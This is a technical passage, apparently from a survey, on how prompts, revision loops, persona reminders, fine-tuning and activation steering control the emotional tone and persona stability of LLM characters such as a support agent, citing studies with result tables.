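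In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of users' affect with the users' own ratings. For 14 days, 19 people described events in their lives to a companion called PAIR and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance before seeing its estimates. Over 1,093 sessions, the estimates matched the ratings better for valence and dominance than for arousal. Dominance estimates did better here than in tests on isolated sentences, perhaps because people could report their own sense of control directly.

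Participants found PAIR more helpful as the study went on, but nobody used a version without the estimates, so growing familiarity could explain the increase. Quan and colleagues found little relation between the size of the numerical errors and how understood participants felt. In interviews, participants said they felt understood when the companion explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings.

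## Which tones a prompt can produce, how strongly and for how long

A state prompt only requests a tone. The program described so far never checks whether the reply has it, and a reply can miss in several ways. For a support agent with a stored valence of −0.4, a designer may want four things:

| Property | What it means for this agent | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Replies are less pleasant than in a neutral mood | Good for valence in capable models, weaker for arousal |
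| Strength | Replies sound like −0.4, not −0.1 | Poor, usually too mild |
| Independent control | Arousal and dominance stay where they were | Hardly tested for affect, poor for other features of text |
| Persistence | The tone is still there twenty turns later | Often poor with a fixed prompt, and varies by model |

### Direction

Fazzi and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with 1.6 to 27 billion parameters. The system prompt gave each model a name, age and nationality, and described its mood with one of five phrases for valence, such as "very negative (unpleasant)", and one of five for arousal, such as "excited (wide-awake)". Each model then gave 250 replies to neutral lines from a scripted partner. A regression model scored the affect in the replies, and the researchers calculated rank correlations between these scores and the requested affect. They repeated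 the test with example utterances in the prompt.

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Valence, with examples | Arousal, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
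| Phi 3.5 3.8B | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| OpenChat 7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Orca 2 7B | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Valence was easier to control than arousal in all twelve models. Mistral, for example, could sound happy or unhappy on request, but hardly calm or excited. Without examples, seven models barely followed either instruction. Adding examples raised the average of the valence and arousal correlations for seven models and lowered it for four. The researchers found no significant difference overall, though their test did not account for the same models appearing in both conditions.

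The scorer's reported correlation with human ratings is 0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal. If these figures are right, a weak scorer doesn't explain the low arousal results. But most scorers do better on valence than on arousal, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

### Strength

Fazzi and colleagues found that replies tended to be more pleasant and calmer than the prompt specified. In their longer dialogues, replies to prompts for negative moods often scored more than two levels too high on valence, enough to turn "very negative" into "neutral". When the prompt specified high arousal, replies scored up to one level too low.

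Replies also tend to be too mild. In the gain test by Kim and Khalid, a request for a valence of 1 produced an average of about 0.19. A rough formula combines the shift and the low gain:

```
tone of reply = b + g × requested tone
```

Here g is the gain, and b is the tone the model produces when asked for a neutral one. Suppose an assistant's usual politeness gives b = 0.3, and g = 0.5. A request for −0.4 then produces 0.1, which is still slightly pleasant, and a request for −1 produces only −0.2. The stored state could therefore fall to the bottom of its scale, and the customer might notice little more than a lack of enthusiasm.

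A program can compensate by exaggerating the request, but only within limits. To get a reply at −0.4, this one would have to request −1.4, which is off the scale. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that prompts offer little control over intensity, so stronger wording may not help either. A designer may do better with three or four tones that readers can tell apart than with a fine scale whose steps don't show in the replies.

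### Negative tones in newer models

More recent models also tend to produce pleasant text. Zhang and Zhong found that Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B rarely expressed anger or disgust by default, even when the user's message did. A one-line system prompt changed their tone considerably, but when told to be emotional, they overused sadness. A model told that its character is displeased might therefore sound sorry when the designer wanted it to sound annoyed.

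Language models that play customers show the same tendency. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them uniformly polite and never really frustrated. Support agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the same politeness in simulated shoppers, especially in after-sales disputes. A developer who tests an affect state on simulated customers will therefore probably see too little anger in both the estimator's input and the replies.

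Open anger seems easier to produce than cold hostility. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels. Another model then scored how faithful each performance was, deducting points for anything out of character:

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Morally admirable | 3.21 |
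| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Selfish | 2.71 |
| Villainous | 2.62 |

The largest drop came with characters who were selfish but not outright villains. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable bully in *Trainspotting*, was among the villains that models played best, while Dr Traylor, the cold and manipulative captor in *A Little Life*, was among the worst. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

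An outburst and quiet contempt both have low valence, but an outburst has high arousal, while quiet contempt has low arousal and high dominance. Yi and colleagues did not measure affect, and the villains who gave models trouble were often deceitful as well as cold. Still, a designer who wants an icy character should test for it separately instead of assuming that a model that can play an angry character can also play an icy one.

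Some models become negative without being told to. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested models by repeatedly rejecting their answers. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration rose from 1.5 out of 10 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its replies were despairing rather than hostile, with lines such as "Why is my brain struggling?"

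A customer who keeps rejecting the agent's suggestions creates a similar situation. With a model like this, the conversation itself could make the tone more negative while the state prompt pushes it further in that direction, so the designer might need to limit negative states.

### Changing one scale at a time

A designer who lowers valence usually wants arousal to stay the same. The best evidence on changing one feature of a text without changing others comes from features other than emotional tone. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite passages with specified changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. They divided the error into miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are unrequested changes.

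The same calculation works for affect. Suppose a program asks for valence to move from 0 to −0.6 with arousal unchanged, and the reply scores −0.3 for valence and 0.3 for arousal:

```
miscalibration = |−0.6 − (−0.3)| / 0.6    = 0.50
side effects   = 0.3 / sqrt(0.3² + 0.3²)  = 0.71
```

The reply makes only half the requested change in valence, and its arousal shifts as much as its valence. A typical result in the rewriting test is about this bad. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest side effects in its family, but its median was still 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change than smaller ones but had nearly as many side effects. Telling a model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem.

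Requests that went against common patterns were the hardest. Texts that are difficult to read are often formal, and Llama 3.3 70B's overall error was 0.404 when reading difficulty and formality were supposed to change in the same direction and 0.535 when they were supposed to change in opposite directions.

The difficult moods to produce are likely to be combinations such as "very displeased but calm", because strongly positive or negative text tends to be excited as well. Fazzi and colleagues drew most of their target moods from the natural distribution of affect in text, so their correlations are weak evidence of how well models produce unusual combinations. The models also linked valence and arousal differently. Mistral's text became more excited as the requested valence rose, whereas Llama 3's was less excited in happy moods. Arousal in Gemma 2's text was mostly independent of valence.

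A developer can test a model by holding the requested arousal at one value, varying valence across its range, and checking whether the measured arousal changes too. The same test for dominance would be less informative, because estimators are poor at separating dominance from valence.

### How long a tone lasts

Fazzi and colleagues chose the four best models for a second experiment, in which two copies of a model talked to each other for 20 rounds. In one part, the two speakers had opposing moods, with ten conversations for each pairing. The table shows the gap between the speakers at the start and end, on the same five-level scale:

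| Model | Happy vs unhappy (both excited): valence gap | Unhappy and excited vs neutral and calm: valence gap | Unhappy and excited vs neutral and calm: arousal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 → 0.2 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 |
| Mistral | 1.9 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 0.1 |

How quickly the speakers became more alike varied by model. With Gemma 2, they had about the same valence by round 8, while with Llama 3 they stayed apart until near the end. With Llama 3.2, the happy speaker quickly cheered up the unhappy one. In one conversation, a very unhappy character called Alex opened by predicting a disaster. Marie, who was in high spirits, laughed this off, and by Alex's third message, Alex found the thought of getting into trouble together "actually pretty appealing".

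The figures probably overstate how much of this change was emotional. The researchers wrote each opening greeting to match the first speaker's mood, so part of the initial gap came from the greetings. Some pairs also finished their conversation early and filled the remaining rounds with goodbyes, which sound similar in any mood. Repetitive loops like these are common when two models talk. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found them within 25 turns for 35 of 50 opening sentences.

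The mood description in these dialogues was in the system prompt and never changed, so the results show the pull that an updated state prompt has to counteract, but not whether it can.

More recent work suggests that the pull depends on the model and on its partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. An attractor state is a way of talking that a model's conversations settle into whatever the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a style distinctive to that model. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, and copies of GPT-4o mini exchanged compliments.

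When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other's style. Ko and Geiping measured this shift on a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does when debating a copy of itself, and 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. This suggests a state prompt might hold its tone longer in a model like Haiku, although Ko and Geiping tested general style rather than assigned moods.

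Across all the debates, the tone became friendlier, even though the system prompts had assigned the speakers opposite sides. Between the first and last few turns, the positivity score rose from 0.16 to 0.48, and the negativity score fell from 0.31 to 0.13. The size of the change varied by model, and Grok 4.1 remained the most adversarial.

Two models may reinforce each other's friendliness in a way a human customer would not. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, removed that influence by writing the user's messages in advance. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 messages to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with system prompts that specified a sarcastic or a cold manner. The sarcastic replies became less adversarial over time, and the cold ones used more empathic language. So a tone can fade even without a friendly partner.

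For a character with an affect state, this drift adds to the fading the designer intended. If the update rule halves an angry mood every eight turns and drift halves its effect on the replies over the same period, the anger in the text halves every four turns, while the stored mood still halves only every eight. To measure drift alone, a developer can hold the state at −0.6 for twenty turns of a neutral script and plot the tone of the replies. If the line rises, the state prompt is losing influence.

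### Checking and revising the reply

A program can also measure each reply before sending it and ask for a revision if the tone is wrong. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on reading difficulty, which is easier to measure than emotion. The target for each passage was one of five ranges of school grades, and ordinary code calculated the passage's grade from four standard readability formulas.

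With a single prompt, 68–79% of passages missed the requested range. Models consistently exaggerated, making easy passages too easy and difficult ones far too difficult, whereas their errors for affect were in the opposite direction.

In the second setup, the program measured an existing passage and asked the model to replace words or restructure sentences. It kept an edit only if the grade moved closer to the target and the edit preserved enough of the original content. This reached the target range in 92.5–98.8% of cases, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. GPT-5 mini rose from 31.6% with a single prompt to 92.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 21.1% to 98.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single prompts had to produce a passage from scratch, but this difference is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

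For affect, the same loop could look like this:

```
target = tone the reply should have
reply  = model(history + message + state_prompt(state))
facts  = names, numbers and promises in reply

repeat up to 3 times:
    gap = target - score(reply)
    if |gap| <= 0.15: stop
    edit = model(reply + instruction_to_close(gap))
    if edit keeps facts and |target - score(edit)| < |gap|:
        reply = edit

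send reply
```

Suppose the target valence is −0.4 and the first draft is, "Thank you so much for waiting! Your £40 refund for order 5531 will arrive on Friday." The program rates this draft as much too pleasant and prompts the model for a curter version with the same facts. The model might return, "The £40 refund for order 5531 will arrive on Friday. Nothing will happen before then."

The check on facts has to be strict. Zhou and colleagues score an edit by the share of the original content it keeps, with weights of 0.45 for names, 0.35 for numbers and 0.20 for keywords, and normally accept edits that score at least 0.72. An edit that lost the £40 but kept everything else would score 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825 and pass. An edit that changed "will arrive" to "won't arrive" would also pass, because the score detects missing content but not altered meaning. A support agent should keep every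 number, and a second model could check that the promises are the same.

Scoring tone is a bigger problem than scoring readability, because readability formulas always give the same text the same score. If a valence scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a reply with exactly the right tone has only a 55% chance of scoring within 0.15 of the target. If the reply also had to pass the same test for arousal, with independent errors of the same size, its chance of passing both would fall to 30%. The loop would then often revise good replies. It makes sense to check only valence at first, with a range wider than the scorer's usual error.

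A loop can also reach its target score without changing how the reply sounds to people. If the scorer is a word list, the easiest way to lower valence is to insert a word such as "terrible". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their results, since they measured success with the same formulas that guided the edits. An evaluation of tone should therefore use human raters or at least a different scorer.

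Each revision requires another call to the model. Zhou and colleagues' loop used between about 8,800 and 19,600 tokens per accepted passage, depending on the model. A chat reply is much shorter, but the history can be long. Suppose the first draft takes 3,000 tokens of history and 100 of reply, and each revision takes 400 because the program sends only the draft and instructions. At 1.7 revisions per reply, roughly the average in the readability test, revisions add about 22% to the total. Sending the whole history with every revision would nearly triple it. The customer also waits longer, because the program can't display the reply word by word while it may still change. Checking only when the stored mood is far from neutral would avoid most of the extra tokens and delay.

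Generating several replies and choosing the best is simpler, but it depends on the model producing a suitable one. In the rewriting test by Chang and colleagues, the best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a lower error than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Beyond four attempts, doubling the number reduced the error by at most 0.031. Strong emotion may not appear in any of the replies. When Kim and Khalid generated sixteen candidates per prompt with extra randomness, the most extreme arousal in each set averaged only about 0.15 from neutral. Specific instructions for a revision could move the tone further from neutral, but the readability loop was also least accurate at the ends of its scale.

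A cheaper option is to correct the next request instead of the current reply. The program scores each reply after sending it and adds the error to what it asks for next time:

```
next request = last request + (target - measured tone)
```

With the earlier values of b = 0.3 and g = 0.5, and a constant target of −0.2, this gives:

| Turn | Requested valence | Valence of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
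| 2 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.15 |

The error halves each turn without extra calls to the chat model, and the same correction would gradually offset drift. The correction can't help with the first reply. This model also can't reach a tone below −0.2, since the request is already approaching −1. The program has to store the request separately from the affect state. Otherwise, the update rule would treat the exaggerated request as the character's actual mood, and the character would take longer to recover.

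## Comparison with persona prompts

A persona prompt describes who a character is and stays the same however the user behaves, while the program rewrites a state prompt as the character's mood changes.

A persona prompt can also describe how the mood should change. For example, a developer might write, "You are Sam, a support agent. You are usually cheerful, but repeated rudeness wears you down, and you need a few messages to warm up again." The model has to infer from the transcript how annoyed Sam should be. With an affect state, the program calculates this and puts the result in the prompt.

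A stored state is therefore worth adding only if the model does the calculation badly or can't do it because the transcript is missing, as in a new chat the next morning. Even then, a one-line note that yesterday's chat ended badly might work just as well.

### One complaint under both methods

The two methods combine easily. The persona sets a baseline b, and the conversation adds a temporary deviation s, which the program updates by smoothing:

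```
s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.3 * (â(t) − s(t))
mood   = b + s(t+1), kept between −1 and 1
```

A neutral message has an estimate of 0, so in a neutral conversation s fades and the mood returns to b. The table shows valence over a six-message complaint, using the wording bands from the section on state prompts. Cheerful Sam has a baseline of 0.38, taken from ALMA's "slightly relaxed" character, and grumpy Sam has a baseline of −0.30.

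| Customer's message | Estimate | State prompt alone | Cheerful Sam with state | Grumpy Sam with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my refund for order 5531?" | 0 | 0.00, no mood given | 0.38, fairly pleased | −0.30, slightly displeased |
| "You promised it last week!" | −0.51 | −0.15, slightly displeased | 0.23, slightly pleased | −0.45, fairly displeased |
| "This is the third time I have asked." | −0.51 | −0.26, slightly displeased | 0.12, slightly pleased | −0.56, fairly displeased |
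| "You are useless." | −0.51 | −0.34, slightly displeased | 0.04, no mood given | −0.64, fairly displeased |
| "It has just arrived." | 0 | −0.23, slightly displeased | 0.15, slightly pleased | −0.53, fairly displeased |
| "Thank you for sorting it out." | 0.40 | −0.04, no mood given | 0.34, slightly pleased | −0.34, slightly displeased |

With a persona prompt alone, the instructions would be identical in all six rows, so any change in tone would have to come from how the model interprets the transcript. A state prompt alone would give every character the same moods. With both prompts combined, the insults leave cheerful Sam neutral and bring grumpy Sam close to "very displeased".

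The combined version still needs the persona prompt, because three numbers can't encode Sam's job, vocabulary or authority to promise refunds. The persona prompt should describe Sam as "usually cheerful", because "always cheerful" would contradict the state prompt after a quarrel.

A persona can also determine how strongly events affect the character. In *Agent Sociodrama* (2026), a system for teams of LLM agents, each agent has a fixed persona and a changing valence, and the persona's traits influence each update. If Sam were thick-skinned, the formula above could halve every estimate, so the three angry messages would lower the mood by 0.17 instead of 0.34.

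*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher et al., 2026) describes a system for training medical staff that combines a fixed role description with a changing description of a virtual patient's state. The role description gives the patient's name and age. A second part of the system prompt describes the patient's current dominance and warmth, using one of five prewritten paragraphs for each.

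The program draws the next level of each scale at random. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the current level, 0.3 to the previous probabilities, and 0.1 each to the default and the user's behaviour. The default therefore has at least about a 10% chance of being drawn on every turn. This may explain why the patient sometimes jumped back to its domineering default in long conversations. The smoothing rule above can't make such jumps because it returns to its baseline gradually.

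Pielage and colleagues ran a study with 40 participants in which a simulated patient started out hostile, and its stored warmth rose as people treated it kindly. They did not test a patient with a fixed persona, which might have softened too.

### Persona drift

A model's behaviour can gradually move away from the character its persona prompt assigns, which is called persona drift. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself.

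In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Another model rated how well each reply fitted the character.

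The personas weakened in both kinds of conversation, but more in those with ordinary requests. That is a bad sign for support agents, which mostly handle requests. Larger models drifted less from their personas, but even the largest drifted measurably. The conversations ran to 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

The models drifted towards the way they behave without a persona. By the end, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters' replies from the models' ordinary ones. A grumpy Sam would probably become politer over time. The conversations all fitted within the models' length limits, so the persona prompt was still in the input. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing transcript dilutes its influence.

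Without a persona, a model can instead drift from its default manner. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' activations in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. Companion chatbots have many therapy-like conversations, and Subaharan's test used a philosophical one.

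Part of the drift can come from how a program labels the transcript. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), pairs of models played a client and an adviser. With ordinary labels, human annotators found that a speaker had slipped into its partner's role in 9–82% of conversations, depending on the models. When the program relabelled the history from each speaker's point of view, as "self" and "partner", the annotators found no such cases.

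Relabelling also reduced drift in how the clients described their emotions for all three models Luo and Laban tested. It makes sense for a developer with several characters in one conversation to fix the labels before adding a mood system.

### Why repetition alone might help

A state prompt next to the latest message gives the model a fresh instruction about its character just before it replies. This may counteract drift even if the numbers in the prompt contribute nothing. In the example above, Grumpy Sam's state prompt contains "fairly displeased" four times in a row, and repeating "You are a grumpy support agent" might have had the same effect.

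The problem is worse if the stored state hardly changes. *UXBench Pro* (2026) asked language models playing users to rate their own experience on four five-point scales as a conversation went on. Depending on the model, all four ratings stayed at their first values in 8–82% of conversations. A program that used such ratings as its affect state would often repeat a fixed prompt.

Repetition does reduce drift in other tasks. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 brought simulated users' behaviour closer to what the researchers intended. Drift in those conversations also levelled off by itself.

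### Leins and colleagues' test of reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of persona reminders. It covers 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and told a friend about a day at school. The student's symptoms were either strong or moderate. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and DeepSeek always played the friend. Every conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker.

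After every four turns, all four models rated the latest four messages on an 18-item questionnaire about ADHD symptoms. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 54. The raters did not see the persona prompt. The researchers averaged the four ratings each time, which gave seven scores per conversation.

Of the six conditions they compared, one had no reminders, two repeated the full persona prompt, and two used a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. For each of these texts, one condition sent it on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, and the other sent it only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first score.

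In the sixth condition, the program also waited for the score to change, but another model then wrote new instructions. This model received the persona, the last four messages and a table of the student's first and current scores on each item. If restlessness had faded, for example, the model could suggest a way to show it in the current situation. In all five conditions with added text, the program inserted the text before a single reply and then removed it.

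| Added text | Timing | Times sent | Average score, first → last | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 27.5 → 7.6 | |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After a change in score | 4 (median) | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After a change in score | 5 (median) | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
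| Instructions from measured behaviour | After a change in score | 3 (median) | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of added text slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points in the best condition and 19.9 points without reminders, a 61% smaller drop. The 87% figure makes that condition look closer to a complete fix than it was, because the percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the added text could first have an effect.

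Sending reminders only after a measured change worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, and it used no fewer reminders. Such a trigger can act only after the behaviour has drifted. This suggests that sending a state prompt every turn is a reasonable default.

The full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, though the difference was not statistically reliable for strong or moderate symptoms considered separately. With the moderate persona, the short reminder had no reliable benefit. If the same is true of moods, a mild mood may need an explicit description each time, while "stay in character" may be enough for a furious character.

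The effect of a reminder also seems to fade quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the program had just repeated the persona, and fell by an average of 5.2 when it hadn't. The 5.2-point average includes the steep drop at the start of the conversation, which inflates the difference.

A follow-up with five reminders instead of three gives cleaner evidence. The sixth rating came just after a reminder only in the five-reminder schedule, where scores were 3.4 points higher with the short reminder and 4.6 points higher with the full persona. The seventh rating came just after a reminder in both schedules, and the differences shrank to 1.3 and 0.3 points. The time since the last reminder therefore apparently mattered more than the total number of reminders.

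These results concern only ADHD-related behaviour, and Leins and colleagues did not measure affect. The decline may also be partly due to a change of subject. The raters saw only four messages at a time, so if a student described losing homework early in the conversation, ratings of later messages would not reflect it. A mood can show in a reply on any topic, so it might fade more slowly.

The best condition differed from the others in several ways at once. It used recent conversation, scores for individual symptoms and an extra model, and the researchers never tried it on a fixed schedule. The instructions also targeted the same 18 items that determined the final score, which may have inflated the result. The four models that played the student also rated the conversations, and there were no human raters.

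Even if the 87% figure is reliable, it supports a different method from an ordinary state prompt. The extra model compared the student's behaviour with a fixed target and wrote instructions to reduce the difference. This resembles the closed-loop correction in the previous section, whereas a state prompt gives the model no information about how far its last reply was from the target mood.

### Reminders and placebos

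Any new text placed before a reply can change the reply, so tests of prompts need a control similar to a placebo, which separates the effect of a drug from the effect of receiving a pill. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a study of long programming sessions.

The researchers wanted to know whether these sessions change a model's usual assistant manner. For example, a model that normally denies having a favourite programming language might name Python after hours of debugging. To restore the original manner, they inserted two short user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. The first exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, and the second showed a one-line answer to a programming request. The placebo had the same four-message structure but contained simple unit conversions, such as two kilometres to metres.

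In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer in four strict formats, including a table and a list of reversed words, and code checked whether each answer followed the format. In another, Sonnet was asked about itself, and a model rated from 0 to 3 how well Sonnet kept its assistant manner.

| Inserted text | Correct format | Assistant manner (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 1.54 |
| Placebo | 89.4% | 2.00 |
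| Reminder | 90.2% | 2.91 |

The reminder repaired the format no better than the placebo. Without the placebo, the eight-percentage-point improvement would have looked like evidence that the reminder's content helped, but any short, orderly exchange did about as well.

For the assistant's manner, the placebo produced about a third of the reminder's total gain, and the rest depended on the reminder's content. Emotional tone is closer to manner than to file format, so the wording of a state prompt probably matters too. But anyone testing this without a placebo would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the wording.

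Ding and colleagues also gave the instructions twice without the demonstration, at the start of the session and just before the question. This version scored 2.99 for manner, slightly higher than the more elaborate reminder. Position had a smaller effect. In four Claude models, the reminder in recent messages scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher than the identity instructions in the system prompt. That reminder also included the demonstration, so position may not explain the whole difference.

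### A direct comparison

None of the experiments described so far separates the value of a changing mood from the value of repeating an instruction. Wu and colleagues' test of simulated patients came close, but only the version with changing emotions got new instructions before each reply. A direct test would need at least four versions of the same character, all with the same persona in the system prompt:

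| Version | Text added before each reply |
|---|---|
| Persona once | None |
| Persona repeated | The persona again |
| Shuffled state | A state prompt from another point in the same conversation |
| Live state | The current state prompt |

The persona should describe how the character reacts to rudeness and how quickly it forgives, as Sam's does. Otherwise, the live state would contain information that the other versions lack. The repeated persona and the state prompts should also be about the same length.

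The user's messages should follow a script, with a quarrel and an apology, and the estimator should score only those messages. The program can then calculate every state in advance and shuffle the state prompts. Each version would generate its own replies and keep them in its history, since the test should also measure any effect on later turns.

Shuffling the mood descriptions across turns keeps their wording, frequency and average mood the same and removes only the match between mood and events. It works badly if the mood hardly changes. In the six-message example, cheerful Sam is described as "fairly pleased" in one prompt and "slightly pleased" in four, and one prompt gives no mood. A random shuffle would leave the wording unchanged on three of the six turns on average. The script therefore needs to produce large swings in mood, and the researchers should reject shuffles that leave many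 prompts unchanged.

People should rate the replies without knowing which version produced them. One group could rate the warmth of single replies in random order, which would show how long the character stays cool after the apology. Another group could read whole conversations and rate whether the changes in tone are believable. Closeness to the stored state should not be the main measure of success, because the live version gets that state as its instructions and would have the same built-in advantage as the best condition in the ADHD study.

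If the repeated persona did as well as the live state, and both beat the persona given once, a developer could drop the estimator and update rule and repeat the persona instead. If the live state beat both the repeated persona and the shuffled state, the changing mood would be the likely reason. Beating only the shuffled state would be weak evidence that the changing mood helps, because a badly timed mood, such as calling Sam "fairly pleased" right after an insult, could make the reply worse than one with no mood prompt.

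The test would need more conversations than most studies of affect states have used. Suppose raters score believability from 1 to 7, and the scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions, the researchers would need about 140 conversations per version, or 560 for all four. Using the same scripts for every version could reduce that number.

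A second chat the next day, without the old transcript, would test the case where a stored state has the clearest advantage. The repeated persona prompt contains nothing about the quarrel, so a fair comparison would add a one-line summary of how the last chat ended.

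## Comparison with fine-tuning and activation steering

A state prompt changes only the text a model receives. A developer with more access can also train the model's weights or alter its activations while it writes. Both methods can set a tone without instructions in the prompt, but a trained tone is much harder to change between replies.

### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the replies it should give. Each training step adjusts the weights to make an example reply more likely after its prompt. To make a curt support agent, a developer might train the model on many pairs like "Where is my refund?" and "It's late. I'm checking why."

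Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two replies to the same message, one chosen and one rejected. The rejected reply here could be "I'd be so happy to look into that for you!" Training reduces this loss:

```
loss = −ln σ(c · [ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])
```

Here p is a reply's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and c is a constant, often 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693 because p and p₀ are initially equal. If training doubles the probability of the curt reply and halves that of the cheerful one, the loss falls to 0.626.

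Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-64 adapter adds about 520,000 trainable weights to the existing 16.8 million, or 3%. Training still requires a GPU and either access to the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

Language models can write most of the training data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for giving a model a lasting character. The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a nonchalant and an over-apologetic one. For DPO, a larger model wrote the chosen replies by following these statements, and the model being trained wrote the rejected replies without them. After DPO, each model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which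 were then used for supervised fine-tuning.

### Activation steering

To steer a model towards anger, a developer first records its activations while it processes or writes angry text and neutral text. Subtracting the neutral average from the angry average gives a vector v. While the model generates a reply, the program adds this vector at one or more layers:

```
h ← h + βv/‖v‖
```

Here h is the list of activations for one token at that layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), ‖v‖ is the length of v, and β sets the strength. Suppose h had only two numbers, (2, 1), and v were (3, 4), which has length 5. Then β = 1 would change h to (2.6, 1.8), β = 5 would change it to (5, 5), and β = −1 would move it in the opposite direction, to (1.4, 0.2).

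Activation steering takes little data and no training. *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds vectors for five emotions from 100 questions each. Steering adds negligible computation during a reply. But the program needs access to the activations, which chat services don't normally provide, so the developer usually has to run an open-weight model. Values of β from different studies aren't comparable, because some researchers don't divide by the vector's length and some add a vector at every layer.

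### A comparison on fixed emotions

At the July 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Banayeeanzade and colleagues presented PsySET, a set of tests that compares prompts, fine-tuning and steering on the same models. They used each method to target an emotion such as anger, joy, fear or guilt.

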